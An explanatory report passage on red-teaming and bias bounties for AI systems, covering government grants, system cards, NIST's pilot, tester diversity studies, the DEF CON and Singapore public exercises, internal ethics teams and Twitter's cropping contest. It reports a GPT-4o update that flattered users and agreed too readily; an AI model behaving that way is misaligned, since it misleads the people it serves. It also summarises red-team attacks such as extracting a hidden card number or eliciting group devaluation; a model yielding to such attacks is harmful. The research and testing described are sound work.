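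Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) awarded over £465,000 in grants for four attempts to detect and reduce bias. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (December 2025) lists the shortage of demographic data among the main obstacles. Organisations worry about breaking privacy law and losing the public's trust, and the data they do have may be poor.

One of the projects, by the company Coefficient Systems, used made-up CVs to get round the shortage. For each of four jobs, the team generated eight CVs that differed only in the name. It then had each of nine language models rank them 200 times per job, for a total of 7,200 rankings. The models showed racial and gender bias, but its direction depended on the job. One model favoured Black candidates and tended to prefer women for a post in human resources, but favoured Asian candidates and tended to prefer men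 for senior software engineer. Averaging the two jobs could hide much of this, as pooling did in the pymetrics data.

The project at King's College London needed real patient records to find faults that changing a name would not have exposed. Its researchers used the records of more than 10,000 patients to study a model for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital. The model did worse for patients with short medical records, who included younger patients and emergency admissions. The training data also under-represented women, because of gender disparities in how hospitals identify cardiac arrest.

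DSIT reports that all four projects detected some bias, which slightly overstates the results. The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a model that judges whether financial news is positive or negative, and found no significant disparity between texts about the Global North and the Global South. It did find that the model performed inconsistently on real news and that adding a large number to a text could change the result, but these weaknesses are not obviously unfair.

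DSIT also suggests getting round the shortage of demographic data by having a trusted intermediary hold it on the organisation's behalf, or by using a proxy, such as estimating ethnicity from surnames. A proxy puts some people in the wrong group, which usually makes a real gap look smaller. In the EU, the AI Act's new permission to use sensitive data should also help.

A gap can be hard to close even after a team has found it. DSIT warns that some common repairs, such as giving extra weight to a disadvantaged group in the training data, may be interpreted as positive discrimination, and that purely technical fixes can breach British equality law. A red team that recommends a repair may therefore need legal advice before engineers start work on it.

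### When nobody knows what the system will be used for

The supermarket's testers at least know that their model will read CVs, but the company that built the underlying model doesn't. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the same language model could help with creative writing or summarise patients' records, and that the consequences of a mistake would be very different. So the developers of general-purpose models mostly run general tests and publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model.

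Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, runs to more than 200 pages, about seven of which cover bias and integrity. Those pages report three tests: one of political even-handedness, one of election integrity, and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The benchmark is a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions can't be answered from the text, and a model shows bias if it picks the person who fits the stereotype instead of answering that it can't tell. Anthropic ran the same three tests for a model card in June and for Claude Opus 4.8. Repeating the tests makes it easier to compare models, but none of them tests decisions about jobs, loans or benefits.

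The political test shows how much such results depend on the measure and on who does the grading. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave six models thousands of prompts and had an AI model compare how each one treated opposing political views. According to Fortune (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. But eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports that Llama 4 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 31% to 28%, on how often a model acknowledged opposing viewpoints, another measure in the same test.

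Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The company's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A recruiter's AI assistant could fail in the same way, by fully assessing one applicant and politely avoiding an assessment of another, and some graders would miss it.

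OpenAI has reported a 30% cut in political bias in GPT-5. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* notes that nobody outside the company reviewed the test, and that all the prompts were in American English and about American issues. A developer that grades its own model has an interest in the result. Still, these tests are large and repeatable, unlike most published red-teaming exercises.

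NIST combined three kinds of test in a pilot with seven AI applications from five organisations, reported in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes the tests as model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red-teaming to stress the application, and field testing to see how people use it normally. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. In the task representing harmful bias, an application planned meals and failed if it ignored a user's allergies or other requirements.

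The results for three of the applications, which NIST (2025) published as examples, depended heavily on the type of test. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| TV guide that must avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |

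The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts and the TV guide did worst with ordinary users, so a developer that ran only one kind of test could have missed the worst result. But the fixed test of the meal planner had only eight prompts, so the poor result may be due largely to which prompts NIST chose.

Even with such simple rules, people found it difficult to decide whether an application had broken them. Four annotators made 964 assessments of risk in the pilot's 508 dialogues. In the 741 cases where they considered whether there had been a violation, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times (15%). Annotators would presumably find it harder to agree on whether a reference letter is condescending than on whether a recipe contains nuts. The pilot is a useful trial of the method, but it did not measure bias against any protected group.

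AI agents are harder to test because they carry out tasks in many steps. A recruitment agent might search for candidates, choose whom to contact, write to them, and rank those who reply. A test that checked only the final ranking would miss bias in the agent's choice of whom to contact. Small gaps can also compound across steps. If one group passes each of five steps at 95% of the other group's rate, its overall impact ratio is 0.77 (0.95⁵).

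A team could test for this by giving the agent the same recruitment job twice in a simulated environment, with the candidates' names swapped, and recording every action. Each run costs far more than a single answer, so the team can afford fewer, and the margin of error grows. Developers test agents for other dangers before release. The September card's chapter on agent safety covers malicious use and attempts by outsiders to hijack an agent with hidden instructions, but lists no test of whether an agent treats people fairly.

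This leaves much of the work to the deployer, who knows how the system will be used but often lacks the staff and test data. The supermarket could run the 400-CV test on a rented model without the developer's help, but few supermarkets would think to do so unless a law or a careful purchasing department required it.

### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that companies and governments rely on red-teaming far more than its methods justify. They analysed six publicly reported exercises, including tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

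That is not necessarily damning, because a developer can repair a fault and then have good reason to release the model. But the reports often didn't specify the repairs or how well they worked, so outsiders couldn't tell whether this had happened. The organisers shared examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases. One published all 38,961 of its attempts, but none published the complete cost.

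The exercises also differed so much that the word "red-teaming" conveys very little. Some paid workers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers reported six or seven months of testing. Testers with little time tended to repeat whatever harm was easiest to produce, so a long list of failures could cover only a few kinds of harm. Feffer and colleagues conclude that treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater".

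They object to using red-teaming as proof of safety when nobody has defined what a team must test, report or repair. They don't want developers to stop doing it, since in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Disagreement about what counts as unfair treatment is a poor reason to test for it less. A paired test can settle whether a name changes a hiring recommendation, even if people disagree about how large a change is tolerable. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and found that 69 dealt only with risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with risks that nearly everyone condemns, such as leaking private data. They consider the attention to disputed risks excessive, a criticism that fits fairness poorly. They also cite a better remedy, which is for a team to define and justify what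 it counts as harmful before it begins testing.

Several groups have since tried to supply the missing standards. Feffer and colleagues made a start with their list of questions. Before testing, a team would specify the system, the harm and the acceptable level of risk. During testing, it would record who took part and how much time and access they had. Afterwards, it would record who will repair each fault and how to tell whether the repair worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose a common format for findings that covers the system, the person the tester imitated, the steps, the weakness and the effect. They expect other teams to adapt it, since a single framework can be too restrictive.

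*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a different criticism, that current practice focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. A better form for recording prompts would not fix this. If recruiters trust a high score and ignore a low one, the harm comes from their habits as much as from the model, and testers who see only the model won't find it.

NIST is working on the broadest set of guidance. In 2025 it asked for comments on an outline for an AI testing standard meant to fit alongside the international ISO/IEC standards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* describes separate NIST advice on statistical validity, which should discourage developers from reading too much into small differences between scores. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft from August 2026, gives a four-stage method for designing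 a test around an organisation's own goals, and covers agents as well as simpler models. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October. In September the agency also published a manual for planning evaluations in the style of its pilot.

A test designed around one organisation's goals will probably suit its product better than a universal checklist. It will be less useful to a supermarket choosing between two screeners, because their developers may have tested for different harms with different graders. The supermarket would also want to know how large a gap between groups each developer would have accepted before holding back its product, but none of these documents requires developers to set that limit in advance or publish it.

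## Does it matter who is on the team and whom it reports to?

People who have faced a prejudice may notice it in an AI system when others don't. Suppose the language model that reads CVs for the supermarket chain describes an applicant as "surprisingly articulate". A tester who has heard that remark before might flag it as an insult, while a colleague reads it as praise. Many researchers recommend diverse red teams for this reason. There is moderate evidence that people from a targeted group rate some answers differently, but very little evidence that they are better at making a model fail. Whether anyone acts on a team's findings depends more on the team's place in the company than on who is on it.

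### People rating the same answers

In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers removed 19 careless raters, leaving 104 from a range of racial groups and generations. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" counted as an unsafe rating from that person.

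An in-house safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% only the expert judged the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the majority did. A company that replaced the expert with a majority vote of this diverse crowd would have let through about 105 conversations that the expert had flagged. The expert wasn't necessarily right, since in-house experts write the rating guidelines and may flag a breach of policy that harms nobody. A majority vote also hides a lot of disagreement, because a conversation that 45% of raters find unsafe still passes.

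Google DeepMind's STAR method goes further and matches people to the groups concerned. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people attacked a language model, producing 8,360 conversations, and 286 people rated the results. Many did both. For hate speech and stereotypes, each attacker had to target a particular group, such as Black women, and about half of these attacks came from members of that group. Most of the raters were members too, but the researchers collected some ratings from non-members for comparison.

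| | Members of the targeted group | Non-members | Could the gap be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the hate speech rule as broken | 50% | 41% | Unlikely |
| Rated the stereotype rule as broken | 44% | 41% | Yes |
| Succeeded in making the model break the rule they were attacking | 26% | 29% | Yes |

Matching therefore changed how people rated hate speech, but it made no clear difference to how often attackers succeeded. The size of the rating gap is uncertain because the paper gives three different figures for non-members when it combines the two rules (30%, 38% and 39%), all lower than either separate rate.

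The raters' written reasons are more informative. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, such as calling an applicant "articulate". Non-members more often objected when the model failed to contradict a prejudiced user, and they gave it more credit for disclaimers. A company that used only one kind of rater would probably miss some faults the other kind noticed.

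Later studies also found differences between insiders and outsiders, but not always in the same direction. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Recruiting insiders may therefore not give a company stricter ratings.

The gaps between groups of raters are small for images. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) estimated a 55% chance that a woman would rate an image as more harmful than a man would, and a 57% chance that a Black rater would rate it as more harmful than a White rater would, where 50% would mean no difference. Women also gave higher harm scores in *Just a strange pic* (2025). The pattern remained after the researchers excluded pictures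 of women, so those pictures don't explain it.

Two studies suggest that demographic traits are a poor guide to what a particular person will object to. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that 10 of 13 traits predicted how harmful people considered a prompt, but together the traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. This is partly because the prompts differed from each other much more than the raters did. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only characteristics that consistently predicted toxicity ratings were whether the rater was fine with seeing that particular comment and wanted it removed. Those questions are so close to "is this toxic?" that the result isn't very surprising, and a company can't recruit on that basis. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a rater's race or sex reveals the rater's opinion.

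### What the public exercises found

In two large exercises, outsiders did what red teams usually do in private. One took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, where visitors spent two and a half days attacking eight language models. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) held the other in late 2024. In both, participants flagged answers they thought showed a fault, and graders decided which to accept.

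| Exercise | Participants | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 6,384 | 2,702 (42%) |
| Singapore, in person | 54 | 2,209 | 1,335 (60%) |
| Singapore, online | 308 | 3,104 | 1,887 (61%) |

The DEF CON counts come from *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' presentation of initial data. It gives the acceptance rate as 45.39%, but its counts work out to 42%.

Most people at DEF CON did not look for bias. Participants could choose among 21 challenges, and the most popular, extracting a hidden credit card number, had 2,350 conversations. The three challenges most directly about unequal treatment of groups together had 1,684, about a tenth of the total. According to The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024), 24% of attempts to make a chatbot call one group less valuable than another succeeded,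 compared with 76% of attempts to make it get arithmetic wrong. Attempts to elicit "overcorrection", such as a chatbot praising a minority but refusing to praise the majority, succeeded 40% of the time.

Some participants came specifically to look for racism. *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* (Shivaram, 2023) describes Kelsey Davis, the founder of a technology company in Tulsa, who was elated when blatant racism appeared on her screen. The organisers' initial data don't link results to participants' backgrounds, and no professional team attacked the same models for comparison. The exercise therefore shows that members of the public can find bias, but not whether they find more of it, or different kinds, than a company's own staff.

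OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints part of the organisers' report, including a warning that ordinary users can accidentally steer a model towards the answer they want to hear by mentioning their preferences. If a recruiter at the supermarket tells the model that she worries about staff taking maternity leave, she may get a harsher summary of a woman's CV without asking for one.

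IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an exercise built around everyday use. The 54 in-person participants, experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, first met online to list the prejudices that mattered in their home countries. They then posed as ordinary users to test four models in English and in a regional language. About 86% of the accepted findings from the in-person event took only one prompt.

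A tester from Singapore, for example, asked for a dialogue between three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, with suitable names. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. These are typically Chinese, Indian and Malay names, so the model had matched each crime to a local ethnic stereotype. Someone who didn't know Singapore would probably have missed the stereotypes.

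Graders accepted 67% of the flagged answers in regional languages and 49% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English, which is plausible. But IMDA's staff graded the English answers, while an annotator from each country graded the regional ones, so the gap may come partly from stricter grading in English. The percentages also don't show how often the models were biased, because they leave out conversations that nobody flagged.

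### Identity, expertise or language?

The case for a varied team is strongest for language, because someone who can't read Thai can't test a model in Thai. Differences within one language matter too. A 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues found that speech recognition systems from five large companies on average got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft, one of the five, later acknowledged that its testing before release had not covered enough variety in how people speak, and it brought in a sociolinguist to help fix this. Microsoft needed varied speakers and someone who studied speech, and a more varied team of engineers might not have been enough.

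There is fairly good evidence that expertise matters, although nobody has tested expertise as directly as STAR tested identity. The expert in the DICES study flagged many conversations that the crowd passed. In Singapore, the in-person experts averaged about 25 accepted findings each, and the online participants averaged about six. But the experts had attended workshops and training, so preparation may explain some of the difference.

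The evidence that testers' identity matters is weaker and more mixed. Identity seems to affect how people judge hate speech, and it may give them ideas for tests. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom employers often look down on. One had worked as a private tutor and knew that parents in some districts wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. He had the model play a parent gossiping about a tutor after an interview. In 45-minute sessions, the 20 testers made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. The tutor's test shows how experience can give someone an idea for a test, but the study had no comparison group of people outside the stereotyped group, and the testers graded their own results.

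Identity and expertise are also hard to separate. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found that Black raters agreed with policy specialists about bias in images more closely than other raters did. The researchers hadn't recorded the specialists' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether their judgements came from training or personal experience.

The instructions a company gives testers may matter more than who they are or whom they report to. Weidinger and colleagues compared about 4,000 of their own red-teaming conversations with a similar number from DEF CON. About a quarter of their conversations fell into a cluster about bias against women, compared with 1% of DEF CON's. Their testers had been told to look for bias against particular groups, while most people at DEF CON had chosen to look for something else. A company that recruits a diverse team but gives it no direction could still learn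 very little about fairness.

### Speaking for a group

One objection to diverse teams is that a few members can't speak for everyone who shares their background. Singapore had about six in-person experts per country, and IMDA acknowledges that such small groups may not represent a country's cultures and languages. STAR's participants all lived in the United States, and only about 4% said they were 55 or over. A company with one disabled tester may be tempted to treat her approval as that of disabled people in general, which is unfair to her and proves little.

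Organisers can reduce this problem by consulting more people about what counts as harm before testing begins, as Singapore did with its workshops. Public participation may also be worthwhile even if it doesn't find more faults. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) presents it as a way to make people aware of how generative AI can fail and to prioritise communities' concerns.

A majority vote can also erase the views a company recruited people for. Most rating tasks use only three to five people per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues. Suppose a company picks three raters at random, and only members of a group that makes up 10% of its raters recognise a certain insult. At least one of the three would recognise it 27% of the time, but two or more would do so only about 3% of the time. A majority vote would therefore miss the insult about 97% of the time, even though the company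 could truthfully describe its raters as diverse.

The simplest remedy is to publish each group's ratings separately. STAR uses arbitration instead. Two raters from the targeted group explain their scores, and if they are at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third member of the group reads both explanations and writes a verdict. Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments rather than picking a side. Rating this way takes time. Their participants spent about 1,600 hours rating conversations, as many as they spent attacking the model.

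### The burden on testers

Testers who look for insults against their own group have to read them. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the testers' distress rose sharply after the 45 minutes of testing, and they became more conscious of stigma and less confident in how others saw their group. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 testers had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and many said they felt empowered by protecting others.

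These effects appeared even though the researchers warned applicants about the content, excluded seven who showed signs of trauma, watched for distress, and let people stop at any time on full pay. Afterwards they offered a guided meditation, held a debriefing and gave out contacts for free counselling. The study measured distress only on the day, so it can't show how long the effects lasted or how months of this work would affect people.

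*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) treats testers' mental health as a workplace safety issue and looks for safeguards in the practices of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. Employees can at least ask their employer for such protection, but *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that volunteers and online workers get only what the organisers choose to provide.

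Inside companies, the work can also hurt people's careers. *Organization Matters* (2025) cites research showing that responsible AI work often falls on marginalised employees, who do it as volunteers and seldom advance their careers by it. The people a company relies on for warnings may therefore be those who risk the most by upsetting a manager.

### When a team depends on the people it criticises

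Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, helped write the five-stage internal audit design that Raji and colleagues published in January 2020. Both had left the company just over a year later.

Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for doing so and wrote that she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Google ended her employment at once, which it called a resignation and Gebru calls a firing. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the paper left out relevant research and that she had submitted it for review a day before its deadline instead of two weeks. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data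 out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

The dispute was about publishing research, so it doesn't show that Google released a product its auditors had condemned. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised to staff for the doubts that Gebru's departure had caused and promised a review. But other employees had seen that managers could end a well-known critic's time at the company within days.

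Twitter's machine-learning ethics team had more success changing a product. After its researchers found that Twitter's photo-cropping software favoured some groups, the company largely stopped cropping automatically in 2021, and the team later ran a public bounty contest. In November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off roughly half its staff, including nearly all of this team. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing over $4 million a day. He may not have singled the team out, but Twitter lost most of the people who could have checked its later algorithms. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the team, co-founded Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that helped run the exercises at DEF CON and in Singapore.

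Interviews suggest that less public versions of these problems are common. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many described companies that acted mainly after bad publicity and judged employees by measures that gave no credit for preventing harm. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, who struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and raising concerns was personally risky, especially for staff from marginalised backgrounds. People who volunteer for such interviews may be unusually frustrated, so the studies explain how teams lose influence better than they show how often it happens.

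The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 people to seven the previous autumn. An executive had told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pushing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft replied that it had added responsible AI staff elsewhere, and it kept the central office that sets the rules for product teams. That is a reasonable defence if the responsible AI staff in product teams can delay a launch, but they report to managers who want the launch to happen.

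OpenAI has been unusually frank about overruling its testers. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and within days it began withdrawing it. According to the company, some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but it went ahead because its standard evaluations and a trial with users looked good. OpenAI called this the wrong decision and said it would in future consider delaying a launch over such concerns, even when other test results were good. The fault didn't involve protected groups, but a red team that suspects unfairness and doesn't yet have the data to prove it is in much the same position.

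Internal reviewers sometimes stop a product. In 2020 a financial company wanted Google's cloud division to help it build AI for deciding whom to lend to. Reuters reported in 2021 that a review committee of managers, social scientists and engineers had voted unanimously against the project, because a model trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. The committee also decided to turn down all deals involving creditworthiness until someone resolved the problem. The vote was in October 2020, two months before Gebru left Google. The committee's approval was a normal step in accepting a deal, which helped because its members could say no without first persuading an executive to listen.

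In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests, then released it in August. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the delay. An internal team may have asked for it, but outsiders can't tell how much say the company's testers had in the decision.

Companies could give their teams similar authority by deciding before a test who can delay the release, what result would justify a delay, and who must sign if managers overrule the team. They could also change whom the team reports to. In a bank, the head of internal audit normally reports to a committee of the board, so the managers she audits can't suppress her findings or dismiss her.

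Job security is harder to arrange. A 2025 California law bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people. An employee who reports that a hiring screener rejects too many women would have to rely on older, more general whistleblower laws.

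## How does a bias bounty work?

A company can't fire an outsider for showing that its hiring screener rejects too many women, but it still decides what she may examine, whether her finding counts, how much to pay her and when she may publish.

### The organiser's choices

The Algorithmic Justice League, an American research and advocacy group, studied these decisions in *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (2022), a report by Kenway, François and colleagues. According to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022), they interviewed people who run security bug bounties, reviewed the research and used Twitter's 2021 contest as a case study. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, reproduce their list of choices and apply it to later programmes. Here are the main ones, with the question of who judges added:

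| Choice | Main options | Twitter's contest |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Anyone, or invited researchers only | Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform |
| Access | From public tools only to inside documents and code | The model and the cropping code |
| Duration | Continuous, or a fixed period | One week |
| Who runs it and judges | The company, a bounty platform, or both | Twitter and HackerOne, with a panel of four judges |
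| Payment | Recognition only, a reward per finding, a contract, or a salary | Five prizes worth $7,000 in total |
| Publication | After a set delay, only by agreement, or never | After a set delay, without Twitter's approval |

Each choice affects what entrants can find. If the supermarket chain let outsiders submit invented CVs and see only the scores, they could show that a career break lowers a score but would struggle to explain why. With access to the model and its documentation, they could look for the cause. A one-week contest has a fixed budget and attracts publicity, but it tests only one version of the screener. If the developer updates the model a month later, only a continuous programme would cover the new version.

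The payment rules of security bug bounties also fit bias imperfectly. A bug bounty normally pays only the first person to report a security hole, since one good report is enough for an engineer to fix it. A second report of unfairness is more useful, because it may show that the first was not a fluke, but a company that paid for every repeat could spend its whole budget on one fault.

Many companies hire a platform such as HackerOne to receive and check reports. This saves work, but the Algorithmic Justice League found that platforms tend to favour the companies that pay them, including when deciding whether a report can become public. Companies can usually keep findings secret. The League therefore recommends guaranteeing some public disclosure. It also recommends fair pay and serious efforts to recruit people from outside computer science, and points out that a company needs staff who can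 assess the reports and act on them.

### The fault in Twitter's photo cropping

Twitter used to crop photos automatically for its timeline. Software called a saliency model predicted which point in a picture would draw the most attention, and Twitter cropped the picture around that point. The model was trained on eye-tracking data, which record where people look.

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's image-cropping software favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) describes how users spent the weekend testing the software on people of different races, sexes and ages. One user posted a picture containing Barack Obama and a white politician, and the software consistently cropped Obama out.

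Tests like these can mislead because the lighting or background may affect the result. Twitter therefore did its own study, which found that the model favoured white faces over Black ones, according to Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination*. The researchers also noted that the cropping tool's design amplified the model's bias. For example, if the model gives one face a score of 0.81 and another 0.80, a tool that always crops around the highest score will choose the first face every time, even though the scores are almost equal.

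Twitter published its methods and code in May 2021 and began showing standard photos uncropped on phones. It concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. By the time the contest started, the company had admitted the fault and largely stopped using the software.

### One week to find something new

Twitter accepted entries from 30 July to 6 August 2021, according to its *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021). Entrants received the saliency model and the code that used its predictions to crop images. They could build on Twitter's study but had to add something substantial to it.

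Each entry included a written explanation of the harm, why it mattered and how the entrant had found it, with the score the entrant thought it deserved. Entrants also submitted the code and any pictures the judges needed to repeat the test. Twitter announced the winners on 8 August at DEF CON, so the judges had less than two days after the deadline to finish grading more than 30 entries.

The Next Web's *Why Twitter wants ethical hackers to fix its algorithmic biases* (2021) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, whose team ran the contest, wanted to pay people for work that many had done for free. In Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, she explains that companies often respond only to the loudest complaints, while other groups have no contacts inside the company. A contest gives those groups a way to reach the company if they hear about it and can write the code.

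### Scoring an entry

Twitter's rules, which Kucenko and colleagues summarise, gave an entry base points for the type of harm. Harms from ordinary pictures earned more than harms that required a doctored picture. Within each category, denigration, stereotyping and under-representation earned more than damage to someone's reputation, mental health or finances. Multipliers then raised the score for:

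- severe damage, especially if the entrant measured it across several traits, such as race and age together
- a large number of affected users
- a high likelihood of the harm (ordinary pictures only)
- how easily someone could cause the harm on purpose (doctored pictures only)
- a well-argued case for why the harm matters, with a suitable method
- a conclusive demonstration
- creativity

Suppose an entrant shows that the software often crops wheelchair users out of group photos. The criteria below are Twitter's, but the numbers are invented to show how they combine:

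| Criterion | Judges' assessment | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Under-representation in ordinary photos | 20 points |
| Damage | Moderate, measured for one trait | × 1.2 |
| Affected users | Few | × 1.0 |
| Likelihood | High | × 1.5 |
| Justification | Strong | × 1.5 |
| Clarity | Conclusive | × 1.5 |
| Creativity | Ordinary | × 1.0 |

The entry scores 81 points (20 × 1.2 × 1.0 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.0).

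Choosing such values was the hardest part of organising the contest, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. The rules had to be specific enough for judges to compare entries, but broad enough to cover harms that Twitter hadn't thought of. The organisers gave more points to harms that fairness researchers had often neglected, such as stereotyping.

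### What the winners found

| Prize | Amount | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,500 | The model preferred slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces |
| Second | $1,000 | It rarely chose white-haired people in group photos, and also disadvantaged people with disabilities |
| Third | $500 | It favoured English over Arabic writing in memes |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
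| Most generalizable | $1,000 | Adding a border around a picture could prevent the cropping |

Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won first prize. According to HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*, he used computer-generated faces because he could easily alter their features. He could then compare the model's scores for different versions of the same face. This gave him more control than using photos of different people, but the results depend on how realistic the generated faces are, and changing one feature can unintentionally change another.

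The company Halt AI won second prize and the researcher Roya Pakzad won third, according to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*. The border trick showed how to defeat the software rather than how it treated a group unfairly, which suggests that the organisers interpreted "bias bounty" broadly.

Several entrants reported similar harms. For instance, Halt AI's finding about white hair supported Kulynych's finding about age. Other entrants looked at veterans and religious groups, which Twitter's own study had not covered. The organisers concluded that much of the bias came from the eye-tracking data. That could affect other companies, because anyone could download and use the data.

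The contest quickly produced new leads. It was a weaker test of whether a bounty can change a product, because Twitter was already phasing out the cropping. The organisers planned to use the scoring rules in internal risk assessments, but Twitter laid off nearly all of the team in November 2022.

### Why small groups score badly

Suppose a second entrant finds that the software often crops women out of group photos, and the judges rate this entry the same as the wheelchair entry except on the number of affected users. If the multiplier for affected users is 1.5 instead of 1.0, the second entry scores 121.5 points and the first scores 81. A perfect entry about a small group can score at most two-thirds as much as a perfect entry about a large one.

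Kenway and colleagues objected to this part of the rules because it gives entrants who want to win a reason to avoid testing for harm to small groups, such as trans people. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) reports that some members of Queer in AI, a community organisation for researchers, had entered the contest and were disappointed that the scoring rules missed common harms to queer people. The paper also describes workshops they held at a 2022 conference, where one of the nine teams asked whether a bounty serves the majority or specific groups. Two of the paper's co-authors, Kyra Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi, had also written Twitter's account of the contest, so at least some of the criticism came from people with inside knowledge of it.

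A company doesn't have to rank faults the same way when deciding whom to pay as when deciding what to repair first. If engineers have time to repair only one of two equally serious faults, they should probably choose the one that harms more users. But a fault that affects half of all users should be easier for the company to find with its own data, so outsiders are likely to add more by finding faults that affect small groups.

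Judges could instead score a fault by the share of a group it harms. A fault that harms 8,000 of 10,000 wheelchair users would then outrank one that harms 10,000 of a million women. Entrants could exploit this by defining a tiny group around a few bad results, so judges would need to check that the group makes sense and that the pattern holds for new cases.

The rule did not stop entries about disabled people and Arabic writing from winning prizes. But Twitter didn't publish the winners' scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the multiplier affected the ranking. Kenway and colleagues called this a missed opportunity for transparency. They also wanted clearer definitions and a better explanation of why some harms earned more points than others.

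### Complaints about money, access and ownership

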